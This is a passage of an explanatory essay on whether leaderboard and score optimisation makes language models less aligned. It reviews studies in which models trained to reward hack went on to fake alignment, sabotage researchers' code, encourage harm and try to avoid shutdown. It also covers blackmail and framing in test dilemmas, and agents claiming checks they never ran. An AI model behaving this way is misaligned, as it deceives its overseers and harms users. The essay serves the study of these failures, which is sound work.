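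The audience's choices may not explain all of even that increase. Picking one of two messages can at most double the share with a given problem ($p' \le 2p$), but Qwen's share nearly tripled. Sampling error could explain the excess, or fine-tuning may have made the model less accurate whichever messages it trained on. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would separate the two explanations.

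Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. Perhaps the simulated readers disliked its particular errors, which would put $w$ below 0.5. This fits the idea that competition for approval doesn't always push models in the same direction, but El and Zou didn't test why the two models differed.

They also asked people which of two sales pitches would make them more likely to buy a product. People chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers, so the gain in persuasiveness was real. The study doesn't show that false claims caused it, since GPT-4o detected none in nearly all of the trained model's pitches.

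### Whether reward hacking spreads

Persuading an audience is one way to get a high score without doing the task well. Another is cheating, as when a coding model passes a test by editing it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the evaluator METR found agents in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation were mainly trying to work out how they were scored. Cheating already makes a score unreliable, but it would matter much more if a model that learned to cheat on tests also became deceptive or harmful in general.

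Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *School of Reward Hacks*. They fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem or simple function that satisfied the grading method but not its purpose. The models went on to cheat in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, fantasising about establishing a dictatorship, encouraging users to poison their husbands and trying to avoid being shut down.

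These models imitated examples of cheating that researchers had written, whereas a model in ordinary training would have to discover the cheats. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. As a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the researchers' own code.

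Ordinary safety training on conversations made this model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable each worked better. The last method, called inoculation prompting, stopped the wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat. Plausibly, learning to cheat with permission doesn't teach the model that it is a rule-breaker.

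*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI paper, found much less spread. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in coding tasks. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, and neither did a comparison model trained without the cheating. However, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in the cheating model, which they consider a possible early warning.

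The studies used different models, examples and tests, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that learning to cheat can make a model more broadly misaligned, but doesn't always. The effect of inoculation prompting also suggests that what a model learns from cheating depends on how it is presented in training. If so, the number of tests a model has cheated on would be a poor guide to how much cheating has affected its other behaviour.

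### Training on an alignment test

Developers can optimise for measures of alignment as well as ability. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, took such an action 22% of the time.

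The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI system declined to do wrong. Then they rewrote the responses so that the AI also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. Finally, they tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice:

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions on the test |
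|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| Same, with ethical reasoning and more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows look equally good on the test, but the one trained on advice did better on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

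Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. A ranking by that rate would have placed it close to Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't train on such dilemmas. But Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

A better alignment score may only mean that the model has become familiar with the test, as it may for image networks trained on a robustness test's own alterations. But the advice data show that optimising for an alignment score doesn't have to limit the improvement to the test. The content of the training data mattered more than its size or its similarity to the test. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave), the misalignment rate was 19% instead of 1%.

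Other material unlike the test also helped. In one experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. These experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models from one company. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it.

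The finding matters for leaderboards because some now rank models by alignment. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. Models that do well on some behaviours tend to do well on others, which the researchers describe as a general alignment factor, similar to the general factor in human intelligence tests. An overall score is therefore informative about models that haven't been trained for the test. If developers began to train on similar scenarios, the score could rise while behaviour in other situations stayed the same, as happened with the model trained on dilemmas.

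Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, should be harder to train for directly because it has no fixed set of tasks for developers to collect. It checks 90,000 sessions in which agents worked for real users for unauthorised actions, false attributions and deceptive claims of success. A model could still learn to hide failures from the detection method.

### Leaderboards and other causes

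There is good reason to doubt that leaderboards systematically make models less aligned, because reward hacking also arises in training unrelated to public rankings. The models that learned to give the same answer to every mathematics problem were being rewarded for consistency among their own answers, and Anthropic's coding model was cheating on the company's internal tasks. A developer that ignored every leaderboard would still need rewards for training, and its models could still exploit them.

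Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the blackmail in Claude 4. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, and the model hadn't learned how to behave when it acted on its own. In their experiments, alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. Those runs used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so they don't show what happens when training rewards only ability.

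Developers also compete for customers who want reliable models. An agent that deletes files without permission is a poor product even if it writes pleasant answers. Arena reports that alignment has improved across generations of models on its index, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers of the 27 models compared. This trend is evidence against the idea that pursuing scores makes models steadily less aligned, but it doesn't rule out a harmful effect, because better safety training could be outweighing it. Even the leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

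The case that optimising for scores makes models less aligned is strongest when the score measures people's approval. Voters reward style, people sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy, and OpenAI had to withdraw a model after giving user ratings more influence. The connection is less direct for benchmarks with checkable answers. These benchmarks encourage developers to train models on automatically graded tasks, which gives the models more opportunities to cheat, and cheating sometimes spreads to other behaviour. Each step is plausible, but whether cheating spreads depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

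To measure the effect of a leaderboard itself, researchers would need to optimise several copies of one model for the same public score, each to a different degree, then audit them with tests that weren't used in training. Arena could begin without training any models, because it has scores for the private variants that developers rejected as well as those they released. With the developers' permission, it could check whether the more popular variants also made more false claims.
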